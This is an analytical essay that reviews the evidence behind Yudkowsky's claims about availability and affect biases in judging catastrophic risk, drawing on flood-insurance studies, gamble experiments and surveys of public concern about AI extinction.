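| People thought homicide killed more than diabetes or stomach cancer | Chapter | Car-death group's estimates: homicide 8,441, diabetes 2,138, stomach cancer 4,878 |
| Lowering perceived benefit raised perceived risk | Chapter | Happened for one of three technologies |
| Time pressure "greatly" strengthened the inverse relation | Chapter | Average correlation for one person's ratings went from −0.33 to −0.45 |

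Most of the statements about death rates are sound. Both groups that estimated death tolls directly also gave nearly equal figures for accidents and disease, so Yudkowsky's summary is fair for the students. It is wrong for the League members, whose answer of 11.6 was quite close to the truth. The 1978 researchers used "stomach cancer" in their tables for all cancers of the digestive system, including those of the esophagus and intestines.

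The post describes suicide as twice as common as homicide, which matches later American statistics. Morgan, Azrael and Miller give the same ratio in *Public perceptions of firearm- and non-firearm-related violent death in the United States*. But the difference was smaller when participants judged it in the 1970s, so the post exaggerates their mistake.

The errors about affect matter more for the argument. Yudkowsky writes that the information had the predicted effect "in each case" and gives low benefit as one of two examples. But low benefit was the condition where the prediction mostly failed, both in the original experiment and in the 2022 replication. The evidence about time pressure was also weak, although one of the other correlations changed more than the one in the table.

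Yudkowsky also gives different sources for the passage on flood plains, crediting Kates's 1962 study in the chapter and a 1993 paper by Howard Kunreuther and others in the book version of the post. The chapter is right, as Tversky and Kahneman had already quoted Kates on the subject in 1973.

### Criticisms in print by 2006

Yudkowsky expected some readers to suspect that these experiments were badly designed. He told them that researchers had already tried the obvious changes and found the results robust, and asked them to consult the original literature because he lacked the space to discuss it.

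That literature was less settled than Yudkowsky implied. Lopes and Oden had objected to the choice of letters in 1991, and Sedlmeier and colleagues had published their German experiments in 1998. On causes of death, Hakes and Viscusi had argued in 1997 that people learn rationally from limited information, and in the same year Benjamin and Dougan had linked the 1978 answers to deaths in people's own age group. In 2005, Hertwig and colleagues had compared four explanations of the errors. His reference list includes none of these works.

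A short survey of ten topics cannot cover every dispute, and the 2005 study was only a year old when Yudkowsky wrote the draft. The study also partly supported availability, in the form of recalled deaths among people one knows. Leaving out the work by Benjamin and colleagues is harder to excuse, because Bostrom discussed it in the same paper that Yudkowsky cites for the good-story bias.

A commenter on the post soon repeated part of this criticism, making much the same argument as Benjamin and Dougan, apparently without knowing their work. The commenter looked up American figures for 2003 and found that accidents were the leading cause of death until the age of 34. Suicide was more common than homicide in most age groups, but not among people aged 15 to 24.

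### Yudkowsky's warning about accusing others of bias

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns readers not to use their knowledge of biases to win arguments. He writes that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to fit the pattern of at least one psychological error. He therefore advises anyone who thinks an opponent is biased to show first that the opponent has the facts wrong, because the psychology does not matter if there are no factual errors.

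Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation. A critic might call the book a symptom of the novelist's fear of technology, but that would reveal nothing about how often asteroids strike, which is a question for astronomers. Yudkowsky treats disagreements about AI the same way. The journalist Joel Garreau seemed to find a gradual rise in machine intelligence a more mature idea than a sudden one, and Yudkowsky replied that the speed is a technical question, not a matter of taste.

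Under this rule, showing that sceptics rely on availability does not show that AI is dangerous. People may dismiss a kind of disaster because they have never seen one and still be correct that it is unlikely. Yudkowsky's own list of reasons for inaction comes close to breaking the rule, since it explains why people ignore a risk without first establishing that they are mistaken. He partly avoids the problem by first asking why people do so little *if* the risk is real.

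He also asks readers to look as hard for errors in their own arguments as in other people's. He warns that someone who learns about biases and then finds them only in opponents becomes worse at changing their mind.

### Later versions

Some later writers dropped the hedges in Yudkowsky's "may tend to be underestimated" and made a plain statement of cause. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* summarises *End Times* (2019), the journalist Bryan Walsh's book about eight threats to humanity, including AI. Quist writes that people have no experience of existential risks, so "the availability heuristic causes us to ignore them". Walsh gives asteroids and deadly diseases as examples and says that such threats "have no availability to us, so we treat them as unreal".

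The argument about affect changed too. Yudkowsky had used the affect heuristic to explain why people who expect a technology to be beneficial overlook its risks. Quist argues instead that people judge risks by their emotional memories and have no such memories of an existential catastrophe. This is the availability argument with remembered feelings in place of remembered examples, and the experiments by Finucane and colleagues do not test it.

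Writers who use the explanation have rarely corrected it. LessWrong's *Availability Heuristic*, a reference entry on the forum that hosts the 2007 post, repeats the claim about the letter R as settled fact, despite the 2016 replication. The main challenge to the link between media coverage and judged death rates, from Pachur, came only in 2024.

One commenter on the post, MoreOn, did go back to the 1978 tables, copied out the true ratio of disease deaths to accident deaths, and noted that most people in both groups had correctly chosen disease. But MoreOn reversed the participants' estimates, writing that students had judged accidents to be 1.62 times as common as disease. Yudkowsky has revised the post since the first comments appeared, but it still describes suicide as twice as frequent as homicide.

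## Whether availability explains neglect of dangers that have never occurred

Floods are better than death rates for testing whether people neglect dangers they cannot remember, because people who live by a river remember some floods but have usually never seen the largest one it could produce.

### Floods larger than anyone remembers

In the 1962 study that Yudkowsky quotes, Robert Kates interviewed homeowners, landlords and business owners in LaFollette, a Tennessee town that had a major flood in 1950, and compared the town with five others. *Facts vs. Fears*, by Slovic and colleagues, quotes his conclusion that people forecast floods by "seeing the future as a mirror of that past".

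Most of the people Kates interviewed in LaFollette saw the 1950 flood as part of a pattern, and in two of the other towns most were very sure that more floods would come. People who expected to lose money in a flood tried to do something about it. How long someone had been at a site had no clear link to whether they expected another flood, which fits poorly with the idea that expectations come from experience. Kates's evidence is therefore more about how large a flood people could imagine than about whether they expected one.

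Treating the largest flood in memory as the largest possible is a mistake, even for someone with only a short record. Suppose a person has watched a river for 20 years and its behaviour isn't changing. The largest flood of those 20 years and the next 20 is equally likely to fall in either period, so there is a 50 percent chance that the next 20 years will bring a flood bigger than any the person has seen. Anyone who reasoned correctly from that record would prepare for one. Kates blamed a failure of imagination, but a poor grasp of chance would lead to the same mistake.

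The research on dams that Yudkowsky cites, from a 1978 book by Ian Burton, Kates and Gilbert White, is harder to interpret. Flood damage may rise because a dam makes people careless, but a dam also makes land safer, which is a good reason to build there. If a dam cuts floods from one every 10 years to one every 100, and people then put 12 times as much property on the land, average yearly damage rises by a fifth. The new property might still be worth far more than the extra damage.

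### Flood insurance before and after a flood

Insurance records provide evidence of behavior to set beside what people say about risks. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across most of the United States from 1990 to 2007, using federal disaster declarations to identify large floods. In communities hit by a flood, policies per person rose 8 percent that year and were 9 percent above their earlier level the year after. The effect then declined and was no longer detectable after nine years. The same pattern followed when another flood came.

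Prices do not explain this, because the government sets premiums by national risk zones and does not raise them after a flood. Residents could also consult official flood maps and decades of records at any time, so they learned little new from one more flood.

To see what full use of the records would look like, Gallagher used a standard Bayesian model. If a community has had *S* floods in *t* years, the estimated chance of a flood in a given year is

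(*S* + *α*) ÷ (*t* + *α* + *β*),

where *α* and *β* represent what people believed at the start. Take two towns with five floods each in 50 years, and let *α* be 1 and *β* be 9, so that both estimates are 6/60, or 10 percent. In the next year only one town has a flood. Its estimate becomes 7/61 and the other's 6/61, a gap of 17 percent. After ten more dry years the estimates are 7/71 and 6/71, and the gap is still 17 percent. People who remembered everything would therefore keep responding to the extra flood.

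The gap shrinks if people discount old floods. Suppose each flood, and each year of the record, counts for 20 percent less with every year. With the same starting beliefs and a long record of one flood in ten years, the flooded town's estimate starts about 71 percent above the other town's and is 13 percent above it after nine dry years. A model of this kind fitted Gallagher's data much better than one that assumed perfect memory.

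People may discount older floods because recent ones are easier to recall, as availability would predict, but forgetting is not the only possible explanation. About 5.5 percent of a typical county's residents were newcomers each year. Gallagher found that the model could match the rise and fall in insurance without any forgetting if residents knew only about floods since their arrival. In that case, people would be learning sensibly from a short record. The evidence for this is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which have more newcomers, but counties with more people moving in did not differ reliably from the rest.

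The response to distant floods is harder to explain as careful learning. In communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with one that didn't, the number of flood insurance policies rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Local stations ran more than three times as many stories about large floods when their market had one. Within a market, the rise didn't depend on distance from the flood or on whether the flooded county had a similar history of floods. People using the news to judge their own risk should have considered both.

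This looks more like availability than anything in the studies of judged death rates, but television may also have reminded people that they could buy insurance. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes surveys in which many people did not know the terms of flood insurance or even whether it was offered.

### Why people leave large losses uninsured

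Low demand for flood insurance does not by itself prove that people underestimate floods. According to Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding may be uninsured. The early federal programme offered the heavy subsidies that Yudkowsky mentions, but in the years Gallagher studied, most homeowners paid 30 to 40 percent more than their expected losses, and owners of older buildings paid roughly their expected losses. A cautious person might still want insurance at those prices, but turning it down is a much less obvious mistake.

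People's finances also affect whether they insure against floods. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* reports that insurance rose and fell with house prices during the American housing boom, and that owners with little equity had distorted demand for it. One plausible reason is that someone who owes nearly the full value of a house has less of their own to lose. Availability does not explain this pattern, since house prices do not change people's memory of floods.

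Slovic and his co-authors offer a psychological explanation that does not depend on memory. In laboratory experiments, people preferred to insure against fairly likely small losses and tended to reject insurance against unlikely large ones, the opposite of what economists expected. In the experiments and in surveys, people said they were reluctant to worry about improbable hazards. Slovic and his colleagues thought this understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not live productively if they worried about every remote danger.

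On this account, people ignore a danger once its probability seems low enough, whether or not they can recall an example. The researchers supported this by changing the period people considered. A flood with a 1 percent chance each year has a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of happening at least once in 25 years. Presenting a hazard over a longer period made insurance more attractive in the laboratory, although it gave people no new examples to remember. A similar approach made people more favourable to seat belts. The chance of dying on one car trip was about one in 3.5 million, but over a lifetime of driving it was about 1 percent.

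### Rare events in small samples

Experiments with gambles can control what people have experienced. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the payoffs and their probabilities. The others sampled the payoffs by pressing two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, then chose one to play for real money.

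One of the choices resembles a decision about a rare disaster. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by sampling. Across all six problems, people who read descriptions chose as if they overweighted rare outcomes, and people who sampled chose as if they underweighted them.

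The people who sampled usually saw too little of the rare outcomes. They pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven or eight times per button. In a problem where one button had a 10 percent chance of paying 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw that payoff. Averaged over the problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

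People can have a perfect memory and still have no direct evidence of a rare danger. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, about 95 percent of people will go 50 years without seeing one.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost all of the result. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what each student had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. When the researchers used those estimates instead of the true probabilities, 63 percent of choices fitted prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The students seemed to neglect rare events only because they had seldom encountered them.

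Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest source of the difference between description and experience, but some difference remained when sampling error had almost disappeared, so sampling is probably not the only cause. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also looked for causes beyond sampling error.

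Small samples may explain why people neglect a rare flood, but a further problem arises when an event has never happened, because *S* in Gallagher's formula is then zero and the estimate depends heavily on starting beliefs. Suppose two people both begin by giving a catastrophe a 1 percent chance each year, one firmly (*α* = 1, *β* = 99) and the other loosely (*α* = 0.01, *β* = 0.99). After 50 quiet years, the first person's estimate is 1/150, or about 0.7 percent, and the second's is 0.01/51, or about 0.02 percent, although both have learned correctly from the same history. If the danger comes from a new technology, there are hardly any relevant years to learn from, so the estimate depends almost entirely on prior reasons for expecting trouble.

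The gambling experiments also give a reason to expect alarm. Nobody has experienced an extinction, so people can learn about the risk only from descriptions, and they tend to give described rare events too much weight. Hertwig and his colleagues compared a parent who reads that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after vaccination with a doctor who has vaccinated many children and probably never seen one. They suggested that the two might disagree about the vaccine because the parent learned about the risk from a description and the doctor from experience. Someone reading a warning about AI is more like the parent, unless years of using harmless software count as experience with the danger.

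### Alarm about dangers that had never occurred

In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA said publicly that newly created organisms might escape and cause contamination. Slovic and colleagues report in *Facts vs. Fears* that leading researchers soon regretted speaking out. They quote an account by a writer named Rosenberg, according to whom people first praised the scientists for their responsibility, then vilified them after speculation had spread and "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received".

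Slovic and colleagues explained this by availability. They argued that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. The same heuristic also leads to the opposite prediction, that people will dismiss a danger because it has never happened.

Rosenberg documented a heated debate but did not measure what the public believed. In 1985, Slovic and the same two co-authors listed recombinant DNA among technologies that had "yet to catch the public's eye", and wrote that it might meet the same opposition as nuclear power if it ever did. The earlier alarm had either faded by then or never spread far beyond scientists, officials and journalists.

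Other unprecedented dangers have also drawn very different reactions. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1980s knew it had killed few people but greatly feared a catastrophe. Slovic and colleagues described nuclear hazards as especially "memorable and imaginable". They also observed that people living below great dams generally showed little concern about experts' warnings. A dam failure is also easy to picture, so it is not clear that availability explains the difference. Without a separate measure of how readily people imagine each disaster, the explanation only restates how worried they are.

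The same researchers had already shown one way to test the idea when they gave students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason caused. People who saw the full diagram put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Allowing for the missing causes should have raised their figure for "other" to about 47 percent, but it was only about double the first group's. Mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start than people who saw the full one did.

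Here the researchers chose which causes people saw, so they did not have to infer availability from the answers. The results support the idea that people neglect dangers that nobody has brought to their attention. However, students may reasonably have assumed that the diagram listed the most important causes. The finding also concerns dangers missing from a list, and a disaster that has never happened can still be on everybody's list.

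Researchers could run a similar test for catastrophes by timing how quickly one group can describe how each of several disasters might unfold, then asking a different group how likely each disaster is. Availability predicts that the disasters the first group describes fastest will seem most likely to the second, after controlling for experts' estimates. A film about one of the disasters should make people describe it faster and judge it more likely. If the film raised judged probability without making the disaster easier to imagine, something other than availability would have to explain the change.

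### Whether people neglect AI risk

Researchers need to check that people neglect AI catastrophe before explaining why. People can worry about a danger they think is improbable, or think a danger is likely and still put other problems first. They may also call something a priority and do nothing about it.

Survey answers about AI do not fit Yudkowsky's remark that people give events that have never happened a probability of zero. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In a survey the same year by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 percent disagreed.

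When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 what was most likely to cause human extinction, about 4 percent chose AI and about ten times as many chose nuclear war. The absence of past extinctions cannot explain this difference, because nuclear war has never caused one either. Availability might still explain it, since people can recall Hiroshima and decades of warnings about nuclear weapons. But people could also have had good reasons to think nuclear war was the greater threat.

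General unease about AI grew quickly as chatbots came into wide use. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. Concern lasted longer than one might expect from a brief burst of news, but the question covers jobs, privacy and much else besides catastrophe.

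The widely reported AI incidents of 2026 offer a better test, because researchers can compare survey answers from before and after them. If concern depends on what comes easily to mind, it should have jumped after each incident and then faded, as take-up of flood insurance did. If people were learning about the danger itself, the increase should last longer and be larger after incidents that reveal more about the chance of a catastrophe. The Pew, YouGov and Rethink Priorities figures given here all predate those incidents.

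Warnings can raise concern about a danger that has never occurred. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms, which still worried participants more.

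This fits the recombinant DNA example, but the headlines may have made catastrophe easier to imagine, or people may simply have learned from them that somebody took the danger seriously. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving all participants the same expert estimate and half of them a vivid story as well. The inverse relation between AI's perceived risks and benefits cannot settle the question, because it does not show whether people can recall or imagine a catastrophe.

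### Other reasons for doing little

People may do little about AI catastrophe because they think it very unlikely, and some well-informed forecasters agree with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38 percent. Even a 0.38 percent chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort, but someone who can worry about only so many things might treat it as too small to think about.

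Disagreement among experts is a separate reason for neglect. A person who hears estimates that differ by a factor of eight may decide to wait until the experts know more. Waiting is a poor policy if the danger could arrive before the experts agree, but a person can choose it without misjudging the probability. People who expect the danger only late in the century may also wait, because they assume there is plenty of time.

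Governments also have less incentive to take precautions when their own country pays and the whole world benefits. Suppose a safety measure would cost one country $10 billion and prevent $100 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 4 percent of that population would receive only $4 billion of the benefit, so it would lose by acting alone even if its leaders judged the risk perfectly. Unlike availability, which attributes neglect to underestimating the probability, this explanation predicts that governments will do too little even when they estimate it correctly, and that they will be much more willing to act if other countries agree to do the same.

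People may also see less difference between extinction and other disasters than writers on existential risk do. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about catastrophes of different sizes. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction. But most did not think the difference between nearly everyone dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and nearly everyone dying. They seemed to think more about the people who would die than about the generations who would never live.

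More people judged extinction to be uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and still more did when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. Neither prompt made extinction seem more likely or gave people an example to remember.
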